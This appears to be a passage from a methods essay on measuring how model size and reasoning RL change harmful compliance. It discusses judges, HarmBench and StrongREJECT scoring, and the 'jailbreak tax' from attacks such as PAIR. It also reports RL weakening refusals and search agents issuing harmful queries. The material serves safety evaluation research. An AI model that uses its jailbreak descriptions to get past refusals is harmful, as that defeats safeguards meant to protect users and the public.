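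Matching the order of the problems across sizes still makes sense because it removes one difference between them. Run 1 should use one order at every size, run 2 another, and so on. If all the runs used a single order, the repeats would miss any variation that comes from the order. Recording the seed does not guarantee that a run can be reproduced. When Chang and colleagues pretrained a model again from its original seed, the jailbreaks that worked on the new model matched those of the original only slightly better than when they used a different seed.

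Checkpoints saved during the same run are not independent repeats. If their scores correlate at 0.8, averaging five of them gives about as much precision as 1.2 separate runs.

The analysis has to respect the same distinction. Three runs tested with ten answers to each of 300 prompts produce 9,000 answers, and a simple test would treat them as 9,000 independent observations. A mixed model avoids this:

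$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta_{\text{size, stage}}+u_{\text{run}}+v_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of compliance, and $\beta$ is the average level for each size and training stage. The random effects $u$ for runs and $v$ for prompts allow answers from the same run, or to the same prompt, to be correlated. Every checkpoint from a run shares that run's $u$. The prompt effect should also be allowed to differ between sizes. In the jailbreak experiment, compliance on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, but only 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data.

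Three runs per size are too few for the mixed model to estimate the variation between runs well, so it helps to assume the same variation at every size and pool the estimates. A simpler check is to compute one compliance rate per run and compare the rates with a $t$-test. If the mixed model shows a clear interaction but the $t$-test shows no effect, the mixed model may be treating repeated answers as extra runs.

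### A single run at the largest size

Many groups can afford only one run at 32B or 72B. With enough prompts and sampled answers, they can establish that this particular trained model complies more often than its starting checkpoint, but not how much of the increase would recur with another seed.

To get further, the experimenter has to assume that $s$ is the same as at the smaller sizes. If it is 3 points, a change of less than about 6 could be due to the seed alone. When the comparison is with a small model trained on ten seeds, the standard error of the interaction is $3\sqrt{1+1/10}$, or 3.1 points, so the interaction has to be almost 9 points for 80% power. The assumption may be wrong, because the evidence that large models vary less is weak, and the outlier in the Greek experiment came from a 36B model.

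If compliance rises steadily over successive checkpoints, the result is less likely to be a fluke of one checkpoint or one evaluation, though a run with another seed might still turn out differently. It would also help if the large model's result fit a trend across several smaller sizes. If it departs from that trend, a second large run would help more than any number of extra small ones, lowering the standard error of the gap from 3.1 to 2.3 points. Extra small runs alone could not bring it below 3.

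## Measuring harmfulness in models too weak to do harm

Extra training runs make a harm score more precise, but that doesn't help if the score measures different things at different model sizes. A 0.5B model may look harmless because it refuses harmful requests, or because it agrees to help and then writes something useless. Reasoning RL can change either its willingness to help or its competence.

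### Two models with the same score

For a set of harmful requests, the share that get the user real help is

$$\text{harm}=P(\text{complies})\times P(\text{answer is useful}\mid\text{complies})$$

The first factor is the harmful compliance rate, and the second measures competence. Suppose a small model complies with 80% of the requests, but only 10% of those answers are useful. A large model complies with 10%, and 80% of its answers are useful. Both models score 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.8), but the small model's score is low because its answers are rarely useful, while the large model's is low because it usually refuses. There is also a floor effect for the small model, which would score only 0.10 even if it complied with every request.

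The next table, with invented numbers, shows what can happen when both models get the same reasoning RL.

| Model and stage | Complies | Useful if it complies | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before RL | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| 1.5B after RL | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 32B before RL | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 32B after RL | 20% | 80% | 16% |

After RL, the 1.5B model is no more willing to help than before, but its harm rises by 16 percentage points because it has become better at the tasks. The 32B model's compliance doubles, while its harm rises by 8 points. Judged by harm alone, RL therefore appears to damage the small model more. The interaction (32B minus 1.5B) is −8 points on harm but +10 on compliance.

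Someone deciding whether to release a model may care most about the product. A study of whether RL weakens refusals needs the first factor.

Even the second factor doesn't measure competence alone, because it covers only the requests that the model agreed to answer. Suppose a model answers 30 easy requests before RL, 24 of them usefully. After RL it also answers 60 harder requests, 12 of them usefully. The usefulness rate falls from 80% to 40%, although the model may be just as skilled as before.

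### Four ways to score a response

The simplest measure is the refusal rate. Researchers often calculate it by searching responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting any response without one as compliance, even if it is nonsense.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a yes/no classifier to detect whether a model clearly tried to do what the request asked. If someone asks for a program that secretly records keystrokes, broken code still counts as an attempt. They chose this standard to separate safety from capability, so the classifier comes closest to measuring the first factor, though it doesn't isolate it completely. The classifier's instructions, which Cho and colleagues reproduce, exclude vague or very short attempts and require actual code for programming requests. A weak model that agrees to help but writes only two vague sentences can therefore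 count as safe.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, combined both factors in a graded score:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on five-point scales, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average score over many requests equals the compliance rate times the average quality of the answers that were not refusals. These two factors can't be recovered from the final scores alone, but a researcher who saves all three ratings can report both without further grading.

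Task-based scoring uses requests with known correct answers, so a program can check the responses. This avoids relying on a non-expert grader to judge, for example, whether a bomb design would work. Expert graders could assess open-ended answers, but they are expensive. However, task-based scoring can mistake incompetence for refusal. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as getting past the model's refusals only if it gives an answer in the required format. That is reasonable for the models tested in the paper, which have 8B parameters or more, but a 0.5B base model may often get the format wrong even when it tries to answer.

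| Measure | What counts as harmful | Incoherent or repetitive text | Truncated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword refusal rate | Any response without a refusal phrase | Harmful | Harmful, unless a refusal phrase comes before the cut |
| HarmBench classifier | A clear attempt, even a faulty one | Usually harmless | Depends on what comes before the cut |
| StrongREJECT score | A specific, convincing answer | Near 0, like a refusal | Usually a lower score |
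| Task-based scoring | A correct answer | Wrong, or a refusal if the format is missing | The same, if the final answer is missing |

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of generated tokens could shift keyword-based success rates by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. A reasoning model may still be in the middle of its chain of thought after 512 tokens. If RL makes the chains longer, fewer responses reach an answer and compliance appears to fall. The final answer and the reasoning should therefore have separate limits, with a generous one for the reasoning.

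Souly and colleagues compared these automated measures with human ratings, from 0 to 1, of 1,361 responses. Keyword matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average. The HarmBench classifier, which counts attempts, and the StrongREJECT score, which rates quality, were each about 0.01 too high. Their averages were probably similar because capable models that try to help usually succeed. The responses came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and a version of Mixtral, so this agreement may not hold for a 0.5B model.

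### Size trends that depend on the measure

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models and reported several measures separately. Keyword matching identified explicit refusals. A language model rated how risky each answer was and how feasible it would be to carry out, ignoring ethics. The table shows the results for the Qwen-based models that DeepSeek-AI distilled and for the dense Qwen3 models. All scores are out of 100.

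| Model | No explicit refusal | Risk of answer | Feasibility of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 99.3 | 67.6 | 53.4 |
| Distilled 7B | 97.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Distilled 14B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 58.0 |
| Distilled 32B | 95.8 | 42.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.2 | 65.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.4 | 28.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.0 | 11.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.2 | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.5 | 5.8 | 24.6 |
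| Qwen3 32B | 46.2 | 4.3 | 14.4 |

As the distilled models get larger, refusals hardly change, the risk of the answers falls by more than a third, and their feasibility rises slightly. A paper that reported only one of these measures could conclude that size makes no difference, makes models safer, or makes their answers slightly more practical. Risk can fall without refusals rising because a model may answer a request for a weapon with safety advice without saying that it refuses.

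The smallest Qwen3 model also has the highest feasibility score of its family. Many of the requests may be easy enough for a 0.6B model, in which case the floor effect is weaker than in the invented example. Alternatively, the rating model may score fluent text too highly. Feasibility also differs from the second factor in the harm formula, since practical advice on preventing a crime could score well.

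Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between model size and how often attacks succeeded across six model families from 7B to 70B, except on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where success rose in the largest models. For those requests, an attack counts as successful only if the text actually appears in the output, and they suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce it. For the other requests, an attempt was enough to count as a success.

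### Judges that misread weak models

A *judge* is a language model that grades another model's responses, and judges are bad at grading the kind of text weak models produce. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns that a judge may label a short, incoherent or repetitive response unsafe. Its remedy is to count a response as harmful only if the judge flags it and the text is coherent, then check the main conclusions with the HarmBench classifier. This keeps incoherent text out of the harmful count, but if that text is then counted as safe, the floor effect returns.

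*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often close to 50% accurate. On requests with no attack, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for the Llama model to 58% for the larger Gemma. The smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall, but four models from three families are weak evidence of a size trend.

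These results look far worse than those of Souly and colleagues, mostly because of how the study chose its responses. People labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, they agreed that 1,437 of these responses (22%) were harmful, although the text gives 22% as the harmless share. A judge would do better on an ordinary mixture of responses, but errors among the flagged ones matter because those are the responses counted in a compliance rate. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

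Judge errors create a false size effect when they differ between rungs. Let the true compliance rate be 20% at both 1.5B and 32B, and let the judge catch 90% of compliant answers at each size. If it also wrongly flags 15% of the small model's other responses and 5% of the large model's, the measured rates are 30% and 22%. With hand labels, a researcher can correct this:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

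where $m$ is the measured rate, $h$ the share of compliant answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. Both models come out at 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful). That ignores the harmful answers that the judge missed, and precision itself changes when compliance changes. The labels should therefore include a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses from every size and stage.

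Two judges can also give different estimates of the effect of RL. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and tested it on 1,000 BeaverTails requests. The HarmBench classifier labeled 62.6% of the responses harmful before training and 38.0% after, a relative drop of 39%. A second model rated the same responses for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and its average rating fell from 2.90 to 2.76, a relative drop of 5%. The model may have kept attempting to comply while its answers became too vague or short for the HarmBench classifier to count as harmful. Reading a few dozen responses from before and after training would be a quick check.

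### What a jailbreak costs in answer quality

If a tuned model refuses nearly everything, a researcher may turn to jailbreaks to get above the floor. Jailbreaks can also lower the quality of the answers, which Nikolić and colleagues call the *jailbreak tax*:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the responses that got past the refusals. To measure it exactly, researchers taught Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions, then broke those refusals with eight kinds of attack. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, reduced accuracy the most. It lowered the 70B model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 91% in relative terms, which would take it from its normal 93.9% to about 8%. Adding an instruction to answer,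 fine-tuning the refusals away, or filling the prompt with examples of compliance had little effect on accuracy.

The tax was similarly high at 8B, 70B and 405B for most attacks. Even the 8B model was already good at the task, solving 82.1% of the problems, so the result may not apply to much weaker models. With an equal tax, the larger models would still give more accurate answers because they start out more accurate.

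Souly and colleagues found a similar loss of competence when they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model with its safety training removed. The model was willing to answer without a jailbreak, so any change in its score reflected competence. The jailbreaks that worked best on safety-trained models tended to lower its scores most. In a same-recipe study, reasoning RL might help a model understand garbled jailbreak prompts, which would raise measured harm even if the model were no more willing to help. The main test should therefore use plain requests.

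### Models that comply or refuse almost every time

A distilled 1.5B model that openly refuses under 1% of harmful requests has a ceiling problem, since further training can hardly raise its compliance.

Base models give harmful responses less often than many people would guess. In Cho and colleagues' five tests, the HarmBench classifier counted 15% to 45% of the Qwen2.5-7B base model's responses as harmful, compared with 10% to 27% for the instruction-tuned version. For the mathematics-specialized base model, the range was 42% to 76%. These rates may understate the base models' tendency to help with harmful requests, because a yes/no measure counts a response as safe if it neither refuses nor answers.

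Tuned models often have the opposite problem on StrongREJECT, because Souly and colleagues selected prompts that leading models already refused. Such a test can detect a large loss of refusals but not a small improvement in safety. Adding milder requests helps, and Gao and colleagues, for instance, balance their requests across low, medium and high risk.

A pilot can identify requests that each starting model answers sometimes but not always. The main experiment then needs fresh samples, because some requests will have passed the pilot by luck, and their measured answer rates will move back toward their true rates even without training.

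### Rules to fix before seeing the results

For every model size and training stage, studies should report the shares of responses that refuse, comply and do neither, and the share of compliant answers that are useful. For example, a model might refuse 60 of 300 requests, comply with 90 and respond incoherently to 150. Its compliance rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how it would have treated those 150 requests if it could write coherently. Excluding them gives 60%, which assumes the model would have complied with them at the same rate as the rest.

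Harmless requests of equal difficulty can measure a model's competence without triggering a refusal. Nikolić and colleagues rewrote arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drugs, then rewrote them again to mention unicorns or potions, without changing the numbers. They kept only the problems whose unicorn version the target model could solve. Selecting problems separately for each model size would give the small models an easier test, so every size should get the same problems. The pairs should also cover subjects besides mathematics, since reasoning RL may help with mathematics far more than with chemistry or persuasive writing.

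A study might include only models that meet a threshold on harmless requests, for example 90% coherent responses and 30% correct answers at both stages. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a researcher from dropping any model size that doesn't fit the trend. A model that writes coherently but fails the accuracy requirement can stay in the compliance analysis, but not in a comparison of how useful the models' help with harmful requests is.

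Plots should mark *censored* rungs, where the test shows only that the value lies within or beyond some limit. The model with 150 incoherent responses should appear as a bar from 30% to 80%, and one that fails the accuracy requirement should appear as "too weak to measure" on the harm plot. Plotting either as a point near zero would make it look safe, and a line fitted through that point could show a false trend across model sizes.

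Repeating the analysis in log-odds is useful because the scale can determine which model changes more. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If compliance rises from 2% to 6% in a small model and from 30% to 40% in a large one, the large model changes more in percentage points (10 versus 4), but the small model changes more in log-odds (1.14 versus 0.44). The mixed model described earlier works in log-odds, so its interaction can have the opposite sign from one calculated from raw percentages.

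Neither percentage points nor log-odds is the single correct scale. Percentage points measure how many more answers are harmful, while log-odds account for the limited room for change near 0% and 100%. Log-odds also exaggerate noise near those limits. When no responses are compliant, the log-odds are minus infinity, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the counts of compliant and other responses. If the two scales disagree about which size RL affects more, the study should report both and avoid a general claim. If compliance rises at one size and falls at the other, both scales will show those opposite directions.

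## Estimating the effects of size and reinforcement learning on refusal

Cho and colleagues measured the harmfulness of the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5-Instruct models before and after reasoning RL, a two-by-two grid, which is the smallest possible. They conclude that this kind of RL maintains safety and that size makes only a slight difference. They don't report the interaction between size and RL, but a reader can calculate it from their results table, which gives a standard error for every cell.

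### Eight comparisons with a starting model

The study compares eight fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Six were trained using RL with a correctness reward. Cho and colleagues trained three of these and took the other three from public releases: two SimpleRL-Zoo models, trained on mathematics, and CodeR1, trained on programming. The remaining two models, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and were trained by imitation.

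Every model responded to 1,418 harmful requests from five sets: I-BeaverTails (1,000 requests), I-CoNa (178 requests for hate speech), I-Controversial (40 on topics such as immigration), I-PhysicalSafety (100) and Q-Harm (100 general harmful questions). The prompt template began every answer with "Let's think step by step" and left out system messages and the models' usual chat format. Using one template treats all the models alike, but instruction-tuned models may refuse more often in the format they were tuned on. When Cho and colleagues retested their 32B model with a blank template, its scores changed.

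The two scorers were the HarmBench classifier and the model that rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, neither of which counts refusals directly.

The tests were paired: they compared two models' responses to the same request. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 99 of 1,000 requests before training and 157 after, because 108 answers became harmful and 50 became safe. The rise is 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. If the model had answered different requests before and after training, the standard error would be 1.5.

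### The pooled averages

After RL, the average harmfulness score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006) and the harmful rate by −3.2 points. After imitation, the score rose by 0.828 and the rate by 24.8 points. Weighting the published cells by the number of prompts reproduces both score changes to within 0.001 and both rate changes to within 0.1 points, so the same method can split the average into its parts.

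| Starting model | Training | Change in harmful rate (points) | Change in 0–4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, programming | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | +4.0 | +0.19 |
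| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | +15.2 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | +34.3 | +1.06 |

The whole fall in the harmful rate comes from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model answered about 60% of the requests harmfully before any RL, so there was little refusal for RL to remove and plenty of room for the harmful rate to fall. Its REINFORCE++ version may also have become worse at writing answers rather than safer, since its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 63.6% to 57.8%. According to the classifier, the harmful rate rose in all four of the other RL models, by an average of 2.4 points.

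The choice of test also favors the conclusion that RL is safe. Cho and colleagues tested only whether harmfulness had risen, and they cite the high p-values (0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate) as support for RL maintaining safety. A high p-value in a one-sided test means the data contain no evidence of a rise, which is weaker than evidence that no rise occurred. It would be better to fix the largest acceptable rise in advance, say 2 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. The pooled interval easily meets this standard, but the interval for the 32B model alone does not, since it runs from about 1.6 to 6.4 points even if the before and after responses are treated as independent.

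The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger, because three of the models started from the same 32B checkpoint. Imitation raised the harmful rate by 15 and 34 points, and RL raised it by 4. The rise for s1.1 also agrees with the *Safety Tax* measurements of the same model. But imitation improved reasoning much more than RL did. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3%, the RL version 16.7%, and the imitation models 53.3% and 60.0%. The RL model's gain was one extra problem out of 30, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by just 0.6 points. At 7B, mathematics RL slightly lowered accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH-500. These results therefore don't show whether RL would still raise the harmful rate less than imitation if it improved reasoning as much.

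### The interaction at 7B and 32B

On I-BeaverTails, RL raised the harmful rate from 14.3% to 17.1% at 7B (+2.8 points) and from 9.9% to 15.7% at 32B (+5.8 points). The interaction between size and RL is the difference between these increases, +3.0 points. The 32B model's harmful rate was 4.4 points lower than the 7B model's before RL and 1.4 points lower after it.

Treating the four samples as independent, the standard error of the interaction is

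$$\sqrt{0.011^2+0.012^2+0.009^2+0.012^2}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The same calculation on the 0–4 score gives +0.153 with a standard error of 0.077. A positive interaction in the next table means that harmfulness rose more at 32B.

| Prompt set | Harmful rate at 7B (%) | Harmful rate at 32B (%) | Interaction in points (standard error) | Interaction in score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
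| I-BeaverTails | 14.3 → 17.1 | 9.9 → 15.7 | +3.0 (2.2) | +0.153 (0.077) |
| I-CoNa | 10.1 → 10.1 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 0.0 (4.2) | +0.047 (0.128) |
| I-Controversial | 10.0 → 7.5 | 5.0 → 2.5 | 0.0 (7.6) | +0.035 (0.289) |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 27.0 → 34.0 | 16.0 → 14.0 | −9.0 (8.2) | −0.211 (0.218) |
| Q-Harm | 14.0 → 13.0 | 10.0 → 12.0 | +3.0 (6.7) | +0.105 (0.243) |
| All, weighted by prompts | 14.5 → 16.9 | 9.8 → 13.8 | +1.7 (1.8) | +0.107 (0.061) |

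Only the I-BeaverTails interaction is at least two standard errors from zero, and one such result among five prompt sets would not be surprising by chance. The I-PhysicalSafety estimate has the opposite sign, but it is very imprecise because the set has only 100 prompts. The results are similar in log-odds, where the I-BeaverTails interaction is +0.32 with a standard error of 0.18.

These standard errors assume independence, which probably makes them too large because all four models answered the same requests. The published confidence interval for the pooled RL rate is about 28% narrower than it would be under independence. If the same reduction applied to the 7B and 32B comparisons, the I-BeaverTails standard errors would be about 1.6 points and 0.055, and the score interaction would be almost three standard errors from zero. Cho and colleagues could settle this by publishing the judgments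 for each request.

Even then, the estimate would describe two particular training runs, one per size. If runs of the same recipe differ by 3 points, which seemed a reasonable guess based on other safety training, the standard error of the 3-point interaction on I-BeaverTails rises to about 4.8. The data are compatible with no interaction, a moderately larger effect at 32B, or a somewhat smaller one.

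The recipes also differed in the KL coefficient, which was 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B, according to the appendix. The stronger penalty should have kept the 32B model closer to its starting point, but that model's harmful rate still rose more, so the interaction might have been larger with equal coefficients. Both values are so small, though, that the penalty may have made little difference. The paper also names GSM8K as the training data in one place and the MATH training set in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to ask which was used.

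### Why the theory predicts no loss of safety

Cho and colleagues support their measurements with a theory in which a model first chooses a path, or general way of answering, and then writes the words. On a given prompt, path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of success and $s(r)$ of being safe. Training changes only how often the model takes each path. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best policy applies to paths the same exponential reweighting that describes RL on whole answers, multiplying each path's starting probability by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescaling. If $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the starting model's paths, the average safety of the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_0[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$, and subtracting the starting average gives

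$$\text{change in safety}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}$$

If safe paths succeed less often than unsafe ones, the covariance is negative and average safety falls. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the reward counts every compliant answer as a success and every refusal as a failure. With $\beta=1$, the best policy complies 23% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$ it complies 45%. At the coefficients used in the experiment, $w$ for compliance is $e^{1000}$ or more, so the best policy would comply practically every time, although real training stops long before reaching that policy.

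Mathematics RL never rewards an answer to a harmful request, so refusing and complying are equally unsuccessful. Success is then independent of refusal, and the theory predicts no change in refusals. But the proof finds the best policy for each prompt separately, as if a model could change its mathematics answers without changing anything else. It therefore leaves out the shared weights, which are the only way mathematics RL could affect refusals.

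The paper also derives that, on prompts where safety and success are related, safety can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the path probabilities have moved. When $\beta$ is tiny, the best policy keeps only the successful paths. If those made up a share $q$ of the starting model's answers, the limit is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. A model that already succeeded 80% of the time could therefore lose at most 50 points of safety. For a model that succeeded half the time or less, the limit is at least 100 points, so it doesn't restrict the change.

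Cho and colleagues describe the limit as independent of size and interpret the small difference between the 7B and 32B models as support. The formula does not include parameter count, but $q$ usually rises with size, and in their experiment $\beta$ did too.

The experimenter can test one part of the independence assumption before training by sampling several answers to each training problem and looking for problems that the starting model sometimes refuses. A refusal never contains the correct answer, so on these problems RL directly rewards the model for not refusing. Such problems are probably rare in a mathematics dataset but could be common in a set of chemistry or computer-security questions, and a small and a large model might refuse different ones.

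### When RL teaches a model to search

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against the independence assumption. The researchers used RL to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B and a 3B Llama to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended mainly on an exact match with the known answer, with partial credit for correct formatting and for finding the right passage.

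The researchers then gave the models harmful requests. Another language model scored refusal, answer safety and the safety of each search query from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. On plain requests, RL barely changed refusal when the models searched a local copy of Wikipedia. The 7B Qwen's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 and the Llama's from 96.2 to 97.1. With live web search, the Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1 and the Llama's from 98.8 to 97.2.

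A refusal score can miss what a model does with its tools. After RL, the Llama model refused almost every harmful request, but it would look up the request first, and its search queries scored only about 40 for safety.

Yang and colleagues also made the models search before they could refuse, for example by asking them to begin with a search. They report that with this trigger, the RL models were less safe than the instruction-tuned ones on all three scores, across both families and all sizes. According to the abstract, search safety was up to 68.6% lower than in the instruction-tuned models. But that figure matches the drop from 72.3 to 22.7 in the same RL-trained Qwen model when the researchers added the trigger.

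The effect of RL looks much smaller. In a table about a repair method, the instruction-tuned 7B Qwen scored 75.3 on refusal and 37.0 on search safety with the trigger. The Qwen trained with PPO on local search scored about 75 and 30, averaged over the four triggers that don't begin with a refusal. The Llama's refusal score also hardly changed, and its search safety fell by about 6 points. These comparisons are rough because the averages may cover slightly different triggers. GRPO also reportedly lowered search safety more than PPO did. Still, the evidence that RL makes search queries less safe is stronger than the evidence that it weakens refusal.

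The study can't be used to estimate how the effect of RL varies with model size either. Its table for the larger models shows that, after RL, the trigger lowered refusal from 94.5 to 77.0 at 14B and from 96.0 to 80.8 at 32B, but the table has no matching figures for the instruction-tuned models. Each of the 16 training configurations also had its own tuned hyperparameters and a single seed.

The study is useful for the theory because it shows how the search queries changed. A query that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer, so RL rewards repetition. When the model applies this habit to a harmful request, it searches for exactly what the user asked, whereas the instruction-tuned model more often searches for something like the legal consequences. Over 200 training steps on harmless questions, accuracy rose while search safety under the trigger fell. Yang and colleagues also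 found a direction in the model's activations that controls how harmful its queries are, and the RL models moved about 2.5 times as far toward its harmful end. Penalizing movement in that direction during training, using only harmless questions, brought search safety back to the instruction-tuned level with little loss of accuracy. So RL on harmless questions alone can still change how a model handles harmful ones, because the model applies the same search habit to both.

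If mathematics RL teaches a comparable habit, it could plausibly be "keep working until there is an answer". The theory gives no reason to expect such a habit to apply only to mathematics.

### Safety before and after RL in four sizes of OLMo 2

No published study appears to have trained four or more model sizes with the same reasoning-RL recipe and measured refusal before and after. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) comes close. It reports a safety score (higher is safer) at every training stage for models of 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B parameters. RL was the last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

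| OLMo 2 size | Algorithm | Safety before → after RL | Change | GSM8K before → after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GRPO | 89.9 → 87.6 | −2.3 | 59.0 → 68.3 |
| 7B | PPO | 93.7 → 93.3 | −0.4 | 82.6 → 85.1 |
| 13B | PPO | 90.3 → 89.7 | −0.6 | 82.3 → 87.4 |
| 32B | GRPO | 91.9 → 85.9 | −6.0 | 85.7 → 87.6 |

Safety fell at every size, and most at 32B, which agrees in direction with the Qwen2.5 result on I-BeaverTails. The differences between models can't be attributed to size alone, because the two with the larger losses, 1B and 32B, were also the two trained with GRPO. In addition, the 13B model had three rounds of RL and the 7B had one, and the developers tuned the learning rate and KL coefficient separately for each model. Among models that share an algorithm, the loss was 3.7 points larger at 32B than at 1B and 0.2 points larger at 13B than at 7B. Improvement in mathematics doesn't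 explain the 3.7-point gap, because the 1B model gained far more on GSM8K than the 32B, which had less room to improve.

The safety score averages several tests, one of which, XSTest, also penalizes a model for refusing harmless requests, so the score does not measure refusal alone. The table gives no standard errors. The developers also trained some stages with several seeds before choosing a final model, so the scores may not represent a typical run.

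*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier project that used much the same post-training method on Llama 3.1, found smaller losses and the opposite order, with the smaller model losing more. Its average score on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 at 8B and from 89.0 to 88.3 at 70B. All six models in the two projects became less safe during RL, so a small average loss is fairly believable. But the projects share methods and training data, so the six results are far from independent.

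Besides correct mathematics, both projects rewarded following instructions with constraints that a program could check, such as a required format. A later audit found no sign that rewarding obedience to instructions weakens refusals, although such an effect is plausible. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested five versions of the 7B Olmo 3 base model, each trained directly with RL on different kinds of tasks. A language model judged their answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

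| Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 |
| RL on instruction following | 10.3 |
| RL on a mixture of tasks | 20.2 |
| RL on code | 25.7 |
| RL on mathematics | 35.1 |
| RL on general tasks | 55.7 |

The version trained to follow instructions gave the fewest unsafe answers. The mathematics version was slightly safer than the base model on this test but slightly less safe on a second test, AILuminate, where 39.2% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 35.4% for the base model. Latif and colleagues warn that the released versions differ in both training data and objectives, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. These models also started without safety tuning, and some of the differences may come from how clearly they answer.

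The unsafe rate varies by 45 points between kinds of RL at a single model size, whereas the estimated effect of RL in Qwen2.5 differs by 3 points between 7B and 32B. Giving the smaller models a different mix of problems to help them learn could therefore easily create a larger difference than the one the experiment is meant to measure.

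## Controlling for general capability

Reasoning RL usually makes a model better at some tasks, and larger models are better at most tasks. A more capable model may answer more harmful requests because it understands more of them, or refuse more because it recognizes more of them as harmful. Researchers therefore have to ask how much of a change in harmful compliance general capability could explain before they attribute it to a change in the model's inclination to refuse.

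### The Safetywashing method

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They began with a matrix $B$ in which each row was a model and each column was one of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, commonsense tests, GSM8K and MATH. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. If $w_j$ is the weight of benchmark $j$, the capability score of model $i$ is

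$$C_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The paper's examples of this number range from −7.56 for a 0.5B Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety score, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The researchers called anything below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

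| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
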